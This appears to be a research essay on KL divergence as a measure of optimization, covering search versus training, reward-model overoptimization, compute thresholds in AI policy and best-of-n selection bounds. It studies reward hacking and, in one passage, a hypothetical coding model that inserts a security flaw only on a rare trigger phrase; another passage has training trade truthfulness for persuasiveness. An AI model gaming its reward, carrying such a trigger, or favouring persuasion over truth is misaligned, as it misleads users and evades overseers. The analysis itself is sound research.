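AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, shows how much a network can absorb in this way. It learned Go by training its network to predict the moves that its own tree search chose, so each round of training distilled the search into the network and gave the next search better first guesses. After training, the network played without search by taking the move it rated most probable. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that had used search to beat the European champion. With search, the same network reached 5,185.

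*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 270 million parameters trained on positions from 10 million chess games. The conventional engine Stockfish 16 had evaluated the legal moves in each position, giving about 15 billion training examples. The network estimates the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without searching the positions that might follow. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

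The network's choice of a move counts as about 5.1 bits whether it plays like a grandmaster or a beginner. Much of the difference in strength comes from Stockfish's searches, which were run before the game began. Braun's much smaller network, which learned from self-play, had a rating of only 1,658 without search. The two ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the gap between them is only approximate.

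The 2,130-point gap between the two versions of AlphaGo Zero shows that search still helps a strong network. Measuring only the search during a game would capture that contribution but not the rest of the system's strength.

### Reasoning models and the choice of base policy

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The finished model typically writes one chain of reasoning and one answer. If the base policy is the finished model, the divergence is zero and there are no selection bits, however much the model writes. If the base policy is the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, the divergence includes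 everything later training changed.

A third option is the finished model with its reasoning switched off. Suppose it answers 20% of a set of problems correctly without reasoning and 90% with it. If we count only two outcomes, "right" and "wrong", the reasoning produces a shift of 1.65 bits. The shift in the actual answers is at least that large, because grouping outcomes can't increase KL divergence. This comparison measures the effect of the reasoning without treating each extra token as a candidate.

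Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem 5% of the time and reinforcement learning raises this to 90%. The smallest change that achieves this multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 18 and reduces the probability of every wrong answer by an equal proportion. Its divergence from the pretrained model is 2.38 nats, or 3.4 bits. Even perfect accuracy needs only log 20, or 3.0 nats, about as much as best-of-54 sampling.

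Many training methods include a penalty of β times the KL divergence to keep the model near the pretrained one. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, ideal training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). On this problem, β = 1 raises accuracy from 5% to only 12.5%, while β = 0.19 is enough to reach 90%. Real training falls short of this ideal, and the final divergence depends on much more than β.

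Measuring that distance is also difficult, since developers can only estimate it from sampled answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two per-token estimators. The more direct one, K1, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each token. Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability and the trained model picks the first one 80% of the time. K1 is then 0.47 for the first token and −0.92 for the second, with an average of 0.19 nats when weighted by how often the trained model picks each. The other estimator, K3, gives 0.10 and 0.58. It has the same average but varies less and is never negative.

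An accurate estimate doesn't guarantee that the penalty works. If a developer adds K1 directly to the training loss, its average effect on the model's parameters is zero, so it doesn't keep the model close to its base. Shah and colleagues trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and found that doing this could make training unstable. Subtracting K1 from the reward instead gives the correct average effect, and models trained that way did better on the mathematics and on college science questions outside the training set. The β a developer reports is therefore a poor guide to how far a model has moved from its base.

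The divergence of a long answer can also be large even when the probabilities for each token have barely changed. If training shifts them by an average of 0.02 nats per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning add up to a divergence of 20 nats from the base. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion candidates to move that far. Much of the shift may be in style, such as a habit of checking each step or a way of laying out equations, and only some of it makes the answers more accurate.

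There is evidence that reinforcement learning wastes less of this movement than supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning tended to leave the model closer to its base and to preserve more of its other abilities. To see a possible reason, suppose a task accepts answers in either of two formats, and the base model uses the first 90% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the model mostly produces the first format and is rewarded for it, and using that format every time moves it only 0.11 nats from its base. Supervised fine-tuning on examples in the second format would move it 2.3 nats, with no gain in accuracy.

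### Can sampling recover what training added?

If training mostly moves selection into the weights, selecting among the pretrained model's outputs at inference time should give similar results. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with several families of open models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts, the base models were more likely to solve a problem at least once. This suggests that training made the models more reliable on problems the base models could already solve, but narrowed the range of approaches they tried.

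The comparison gives credit for any correct attempt, so it assumes a perfect scorer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) removes that assumption by using only the base model's own probabilities. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and rescales so that the total is 1. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, a divergence of 0.46 bits. There are too many possible answers to calculate this for all of them, so the method starts with one answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, and keeps or rejects each new version based on its probability under the model. The results came close to those of reinforcement learning on mathematics and were sometimes better on programming and other tasks that the training hadn't covered. The method uses several times as many tokens as a single answer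 on every question, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation in advance, during training.

Sampling from the base model may not recover everything that reinforcement learning adds. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reports that much longer reinforcement learning produced models that could solve some problems on which the base model failed however many attempts it had. Failure in a few hundred attempts doesn't prove that the base model's chance is zero. But a chance of one in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits of search, and a developer who can't run a billion attempts gains little from knowing that the chance isn't zero. All these experiments used fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and frontier models have since had far more reinforcement learning.

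### Compute as a proxy in policy

Several laws use the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a model's training as a stand-in for how capable, and possibly dangerous, the model is. The threshold is 10²⁵ in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's rules with a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them imposes obligations based on inference compute.

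Ansari argues that training-compute thresholds leave a gap, because a developer could stay below one and make up the difference with more compute when the model runs. For example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. The amount of extra inference compute needed to replace training varies by task. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times as much training was worth about 15 times as much search, so cutting training by a factor of 100 would require about 225 times as much search on every move. That is affordable for a few important problems but expensive for a product with millions of users.

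Distillation also makes compute harder to account for, because a second model can learn from answers generated by a large model, or by a small one with a lot of search. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, this separates the deployed model's capability from its original training run. A law's definition of training determines whether the compute used to generate those answers counts towards a threshold.

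Training methods also improve. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less training compute each year. At that rate, a level that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later, below all these thresholds. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

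Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses ways to pace AI development in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The essay responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set limits based on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese summary of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has made total training compute a much worse guide to capability than loss. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

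However, pretraining loss does not measure the optimization that later training puts into the weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can do more damage.

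One response is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this threshold would burden smaller companies and that it is about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakens the objection about leading models, since some of them evidently used much less compute than his comparison assumes.

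backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶. On that view, a training threshold can still work, but regulators would have to keep lowering it.

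Another response is to monitor inference. A meter on inference compute would at least limit best-of-n, since a system with a known model can't select among more answers than it has the compute to generate. But the meter would give the same reading for 16 answers ranked well and 16 ranked at random, and it would miss any selection already distilled into the model. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict what models do at inference and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. Most depend on the cooperation of the company running the model, and none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own model.

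## Do two methods with the same divergence optimize equally hard?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had to move much further from the base policy than best-of-n, measured by KL divergence, to get the same improvement. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracking how the true reward changes with optimization requires many measurements, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these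 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The smaller models supplied the proxy rewards.

The base policy was usually a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people. The researchers optimized it against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked the gold score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, for reasons that depend on how the proxy's errors behave at high scores.

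They described the results with two curves. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gold scores are

best-of-n: d × (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β·log d).

The base policy scores 0, and the gold scores have a variance of 1. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the score would peak at 1 at 6.25 nats and return to zero at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

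The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small changes, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this flaw, but those versions fitted or extrapolated less well.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment with 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats. The curve still predicted the new results well. Its coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak score for different proxy sizes. When they replaced the base policy with one of 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. As long as the method stays the same, then, knowing the divergence in nats helps a good deal in predicting the result.

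These regularities hold for averages over many questions. One question in the experiment was what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, and best-of-30,000 returned one about a pothole. Their gold scores were 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55. Few people would prefer the pothole to the sponge, so the gold model was an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

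### Why reinforcement learning uses more nats

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. The formula for best-of-n can only overstate its divergence, so the real difference was at least as large as in the graphs.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to where each method searches. Best-of-n always draws from the base policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence from the original policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For example, shifting the mean of a bell curve by a tenth of a standard deviation per step gives a divergence of 0.5 nats after 10 steps and 2 nats after 20. The square root of the divergence, d, grows in proportion to the number of steps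 in this example, which is one reason to plot the curves against d.

Loss of variety can add much more divergence. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning pushes a model towards giving its single highest-scoring answer every time. If that answer has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 90% under the base policy, always giving it produces a divergence of 53 nats. Best-of-16 returns varied answers that on average outrank 94% of what the base policy writes, with a divergence of 1.84 nats. Replacing those varied answers with a single one can raise the average rank by at most six percentage points, but it adds about 51 nats.

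The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy reward instead of the divergence. At first, reinforcement learning had to raise the proxy reward further than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. Two of the same researchers wrote in OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law that "not all nats are equal." They described best-of-n as more efficient in nats, and reinforcement learning as more efficient in computation once the divergence is large. In settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall.

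A KL penalty did not remove the difference. With a penalty, reinforcement learning reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

They also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during optimization. If a developer does this k times at equal intervals of d and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is β·d·log k higher. With β = 0.2, d = 3 and four rounds, the gain is 0.83. Two runs of the same algorithm could therefore end at 9 nats with quite different true rewards. The researchers did not test this prediction, and the formula cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

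### The least divergence for a given score

We can measure exactly how much of a method's divergence went into raising the score by comparing the method with the policy that reaches the same average score while diverging as little as possible from the base. The method's divergence minus that policy's divergence is the wasted divergence. Garrabrant's measure of optimization uses the same idea with the KL divergence taken in the other direction.

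The policy with the least divergence multiplies each output's base probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It is also the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if training worked perfectly. A larger λ favours high scores more strongly. For any policy q with an average score of m,

KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ tilted) + λm − log Z,

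where Z is the number that the rescaling divides by. The last two terms are the same for every policy with that average score. If λ is set so that the tilted policy also averages m, its divergence from the base is λm − log Z. Any other policy has the extra term KL(q ‖ tilted), which is never negative and is exactly the wasted divergence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use the same decomposition to compare best-of-n with the ideal policy when each token depends on earlier ones.

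If an answer's score is its rank, scaled so that scores under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-4 reaches an average score of 0.8 with a divergence of 0.636 nats. The tilted policy reaches the same average with λ = 4.8 and a divergence of 0.617 nats, so best-of-4 diverges 0.019 nats, or 3%, more than necessary. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.835 nats, compared with 1.833 for the tilted policy with the same average. The excess is at most about 0.02 nats for any n.

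The small remainder comes partly from using a fixed number of candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and picks the best of that many candidates. Under the same even spread of scores, its divergence is always within 0.007 nats of the minimum. To reach an average score of 0.8, it needs about 4.7 candidates on average, and its divergence exceeds the minimum by less than 0.001 nats.

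When answers don't repeat, the average rank equals the win rate against the base policy, so the calculation also shows that best-of-n gets close to the highest win rate possible for its divergence. Beirami and colleagues found the same in their numerical examples. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that best-of-n is essentially the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if it used a particular increasing function of the reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed that, for long answers, best-of-n approaches the ideal policy for its divergence if the number of candidates grows exponentially with the answer's length.

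But the amount of waste depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 candidates averages 3.24. The tilted policy, now the same bell curve shifted to the right, reaches that average with 3.24²/2 = 5.25 nats. Best-of-1,000 uses 5.91 nats, so it wastes 0.66. If scores are measured by rank instead, the same selection wastes less than a millionth of a nat. The outputs are identical in both cases, but the two scales differ in how much a few exceptionally high scores count.

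### What later experiments changed

The square root in the fitted curves has a general explanation. Mroueh proved that no method can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, if the scores are normally distributed or have an upper tail no fatter than a normal distribution's. The proof shows that the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and this limit is lowest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). With normally distributed scores, best-of-1,000 achieves 94% of the maximum gain for its divergence. If a method gains far less than the maximum, most of its divergence isn't helping to raise the score.

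Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their mathematical model, the true reward is also limited by M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Whatever the divergence, the gain can't exceed σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, the limit for 600 comparisons is the largest gain that about 7.1 nats of divergence could produce, and for 300,000 it rises to the equivalent for 13.3 nats. Two policies at 12 nats may therefore have optimized their proxies equally well but have very different prospects of a high true reward, if one proxy was trained on far more comparisons.

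For each proxy, they found the highest gold score at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M, as predicted, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. The R² was 0.991 when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting. The fit was slightly looser with noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model.

This suggests that the extra nats in the 2022 experiment came from how reinforcement learning works in practice, not from its objective. But Aouad and colleagues approximated the tilted policy by reweighting 8,192 samples per prompt, without training a new model. A reweighting of 8,192 equally likely samples can't diverge from them by more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, so the comparison doesn't cover the larger divergences that trained models often reach.

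Experiments with actual training have given less consistent results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in three methods that train a model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It occurred at different divergences, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a form of reinforcement learning that rewards variety in a model's outputs instead of closeness to the base policy. At similar divergences, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely, but smaller and larger models from the same family did not collapse immediately. Even with the same method, then, different models at similar divergences can overoptimize by different amounts.

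### Large changes that don't matter and small ones that do

Gao and colleagues give two general reasons for not comparing methods by their divergence. One is that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the score. Suppose a chatbot makes ten independent choices of style in its answers about a drug, such as whether to begin with a greeting or use bullet points, and the base policy is evenly split on each. A policy that always makes the same ten choices, but is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence of 6.9 nats. If style doesn't affect the score, a policy that fixes these choices and also selects the best of four answers has a divergence of 7.6 nats, more than best-of-1,000, but its scores are only those of best-of-4.

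Wasted divergence can still do harm. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that the divergence measured on a new task predicts how much a model forgets about other tasks. They averaged over the base policy's outputs, the reverse of the usual direction. In one experiment, they trained a small network to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even one, and then tested how well it could still recognize pictures of clothing. A simple curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models it explained 71%.

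A network trained to imitate the correct labels that required the smallest divergence forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. In this experiment, divergence predicted side effects well, including among networks that were equally good at the new task.

The other reason is that a small, well-aimed change can have large consequences. Suppose that when asked whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol, the chatbot says yes half the time and no half the time. A new policy always says yes and is otherwise unchanged. Its divergence on that question is 0.69 nats, slightly more than that of best-of-4, however long the answer is. If the drug is dangerous with alcohol, every user who asks now gets harmful advice.

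Averaging over prompts can make such a change hard to detect. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a certain phrase, and a coding model always responds to it by inserting a security flaw that the base policy would insert one time in a million. The divergence on those requests is 13.8 nats, but the average over all requests is 0.0014 nats, about 1/460 of the divergence of best-of-4.

### Thirty nats of training or ten trillion samples

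In 2022, commenters on an AI Alignment Forum post, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (Buck, 2022), debated whether equal divergence means equal danger. One commenter, davidad, argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more dangerous than filtering, which means sampling from the base policy and keeping what people approve of. In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned tend to be sound. According to davidad, filtering preserves this correlation, while reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break it.

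Buck doubted that the two differ in this way, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should end at the tilted policy, which only reweights what the base policy already produces, much as filtering does. Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that reinforcement learning often finds text more than 30 nats from the base policy, while best-of-n would need e³⁰ candidates (about ten trillion) to move a similar distance, and nobody will ever draw that many. But LawrenceC did not consider the best of ten trillion candidates clearly safe either.

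Erik Jenner replied that even with equal selection pressure on the proxy, the results could differ, and gave an example with two correlated normal variables. Suppose the proxy reward X and the true reward Y each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Drawing 1,000 pairs and keeping the one with the highest X gives an average X of 3.24. Because of the correlation, the average Y rises by half as much, to 1.62. Training could instead shift the mean of X by 3.24 and leave everything else alone, in which case X is just as high but Y doesn't improve.

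| Change | Average X (proxy) | Average Y (true) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 by X | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.91 nats |
| Shift X, with Y moving along | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.25 nats |
| Shift X alone | 3.24 | 0 | 7.00 nats |
| Shift both, using 7 nats | 3.74 | 1.87 | 7.00 nats |

Shifting X alone produces 1.75 nats more divergence than letting Y shift with it, because it creates pairs with a high X and an ordinary Y, which are unlikely under the original distribution. Raising X with the least divergence means raising Y too. An ideal KL penalty would therefore favour keeping the correlation, which supports Buck's side of the argument.

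But an observer can't tell from either the divergence or the proxy reward whether training took the low-divergence route. In this example, a shift that raises X by 3.24 with a divergence of 30 nats could leave the average Y anywhere between −4.5 and 7.7. Best-of-e³⁰ would raise X by about 7.4 and Y by about 3.7.

Sam Marks described how training might break such a correlation, using a model he developed with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. Suppose a language model has three parts. One produces text that is true and persuasive, another produces text that is only true, and a third produces text that is only persuasive. Training rewards persuasiveness and can change only the weight each part gets, with the weights adding to 1. If the third part is the most persuasive, it gets all the weight and average truthfulness drops to zero. Filtering the original model's outputs for persuasiveness would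 still raise average truthfulness, though matching the trained model's persuasiveness could take an enormous number of samples.

Paul Christiano answered that this depends on a limit built into the example. The model can only shift weight between three fixed parts, so it can't represent the distribution that filtering produces. He thought that with a KL penalty, such a limit on capability is the only way to get this kind of mismatch. Marks was also sceptical that the example accounts for the overoptimization seen in practice, because best-of-n overoptimizes too and the example doesn't explain why.

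LawrenceC offered a case in which even ideal reinforcement learning does worse than filtering. A model can write a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence to which the scorer mistakenly gives a reward of 100,000. The base policy is equally likely to write any of them. Keeping only sentences with a reward above 99 gives a divergence of 4.6 nats from the base policy and returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 times. The policy with the highest average reward at the same divergence returns it 38% of the time and hardly distinguishes between the ordinary sentences. It wastes no divergence, because concentrating on the scorer's error is the most efficient way to raise the average reward.

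Rohin Shah expected filtering to have the opposite problem. Reinforcement learning can change the mechanisms that lead to a high score, but filtering can raise the score only by picking increasingly extreme outputs, where the proxy may be least reliable. Buck concluded that one can't say which method is worse at a given score without knowing the joint distribution of the score and the true reward. He also cited Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under both methods. davidad replied that this compares two stand-ins. The gold model represents a person clicking approval, and davidad was worried about the gap between that click and what a team of researchers would conclude with unlimited time to study the answer.

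## When does more selection make the answer worse?

Buck's point is that the result depends on how the score and the true reward vary together. To see this, we can fix the method and change only the scorer's errors. Suppose first that the errors are moderate and unrelated to quality. True quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of any high score is then quality and half is error. The average true quality of the selected answer is 1.25 for the best of 16, 2.29 for the best of 1,000, and 3.44 for the best of a million. The winning score is higher than the true quality on average, but the quality keeps rising with more selection.

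Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues use the same term for selection among AI answers. The winner's curse alone doesn't make more selection harmful.

Now suppose that a few errors are enormous. The smallest error is 1, and doubling the size only halves the chance of an error at least that large. Among 1,000 answers, the largest error usually exceeds 1,000, while the best true quality is still only about 3.2. Selection therefore picks the answer with the largest error, which is about as good as a random one. A large n wastes compute but leaves the user no worse off than without selection.

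Selection does active harm when the large errors fall on bad answers. Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer reports it exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 is worthless and gets a score just above 1. The system returns a good answer only if none of the n candidates is worthless, so the average true quality is

0.999ⁿ × n/(n+1).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the error, and the second is the benefit of having more candidates to choose from. Quality peaks at n = 31. By n = 10,000, nearly every answer the system shows is worthless.

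### How far selection can magnify errors

Developers usually test a scorer on ordinary outputs of the base policy, but selection changes which outputs matter. A short calculation limits how much worse the scorer can be on the selected answers. Write L for an answer's likelihood ratio and e for the size of the scorer's error on it. The average error after selection is the average of L × e over the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

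average error after selection ≤ √(average of L² × average of e²) = √(C × ε²).

Both averages are over the base policy. The first, the average of L², equals the version of the coverage coefficient C that averages L over the selected answers, because selection multiplies each answer's weight by L. The second, ε², is the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary outputs. We call the result the exposure bound.

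For best-of-n without repeated answers, L is n·uⁿ⁻¹ for an answer of rank u. C, the average of L², is n²/(2n−1), or about n/2. It is 8.3 with 16 candidates and 500 with 1,000. With 1,000 candidates, the KL divergence is only 5.9 nats, but the scorer's average error on selected answers can be about 22 (√500) times its root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs.

The table shows the bound for the scorer that overrates one answer in 1,000. The scorer's mean squared error is 0.001, so its root-mean-square error is 0.032.

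| Candidates, n | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient, C | Average error on selected answers | Exposure bound | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 0.016 | 0.091 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 2.47 | 15.8 | 0.031 | 0.126 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 32.3 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 500 | 0.632 | 0.707 | 0.37 |

At n = 1,000 the error comes close to the bound. At small n a simpler limit is tighter. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the average error can grow at most n-fold. If the average error is 0.001 before selection, the limit at n = 16 is 0.016, and the actual error is almost exactly that. The error can also be well below both limits. For example, if a scorer overrates every answer by 0.1, the average error stays at 0.1 after any amount of selection.

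KL divergence is a poor guide to C because it averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which reduces the influence of the largest ratios. When scores are normally distributed, exponential tilting reaches the same average score as best-of-1,000 with slightly lower KL divergence, the lowest possible for that score. But its coverage coefficient C is about 36,000, compared with 500 for best-of-1,000, so the scorer's error could grow 190-fold instead of 22-fold.

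### What any selection method can achieve

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used these quantities to study the best a system can do with an imperfect scorer. In their framework, a method can draw answers from the base policy and see each answer's score and probability, but never its true reward. They judge the method by its regret, which is how far its average true reward falls below that of a good comparison policy. The coverage coefficient now describes the comparison policy and measures how rare its answers are under the base policy.

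They prove that no method can always avoid this gap. For any method and any coverage coefficient C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a true reward and a scorer with mean squared error ε² for which the regret is at least ¼√(C × ε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, that regret is at least 0.025, however much computation the method uses. This is because several true rewards are compatible with the same scores, and a method that uses only the scores can't determine which is correct.

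Best-of-n can do worse than this minimum. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

C/n + √(n × ε²).

The first term falls as n grows because the candidates are more likely to include an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second rises because a larger sample is more likely to include rare answers, whose scores may be badly wrong. Huang and colleagues also prove that this second loss can occur. For any n above a small minimum, they construct a case where best-of-n loses about √(n × ε²), even though good answers are easy to find.

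Choosing n to balance the two terms still leaves best-of-n with a regret that shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the minimum regret for an ideal method shrinks as ε. If ε is 0.001 and C is small, the ideal regret is around 0.001, while best-of-n may have a regret of around 0.01, using about 100 candidates. The underlying difficulty is that n sets both how many answers the system examines and how strongly it relies on the scorer.

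However, tuned best-of-n does nearly as well as any method can if the comparison policy raises no answer's base probability by more than a modest factor. This happens when answers are either right or wrong and the comparison policy picks among the right ones in proportion to their base probabilities. If 5% of base answers are correct, each correct answer becomes exactly 20 times as likely, so the largest probability ratio equals the average ratio over the comparison policy's answers.

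### A method that stops trusting high scores

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives n only the first job. It aims for the policy that maximizes the average score minus a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence, which they define as (C − 1)/2. The penalty therefore acts directly on the coverage coefficient. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by

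(score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ,

where λ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.25, the cut-off is 0.33 and the answers have probabilities of 0%, 7%, 27% and 67%. The algorithm estimates the cut-off from n samples and then accepts or rejects answers at random with the right probabilities.

The weights rise linearly with the score, which limits how much more likely any answer can become. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, an answer can become about 20 times as likely. Exponential tilting with the same β can make it e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches the minimum regret up to a constant factor if β is chosen well for the problem. For a fixed β, more samples never push the algorithm's performance below a guaranteed level. But the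 best β depends on both C and the scorer's error, which a developer usually doesn't know.

### The same n with different scorers

The experiments used three sets of questions: school mathematics from GSM8K, harder competition mathematics, and college mathematics and chemistry. For each question, the researchers generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew samples from them. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K at n = 8,192, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy. OASST is a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ARMO is a newer one with 8 billion.

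| Base model | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Llama 3, 3B | OASST | −4.4% | +5.2% |
| Llama 3, 3B | ARMO | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | ARMO | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With Mistral, the same 13 bits of selection lowered accuracy by 12% or raised it by 64%, depending on the scorer. The KL formula gives 8.0 nats in both cases.

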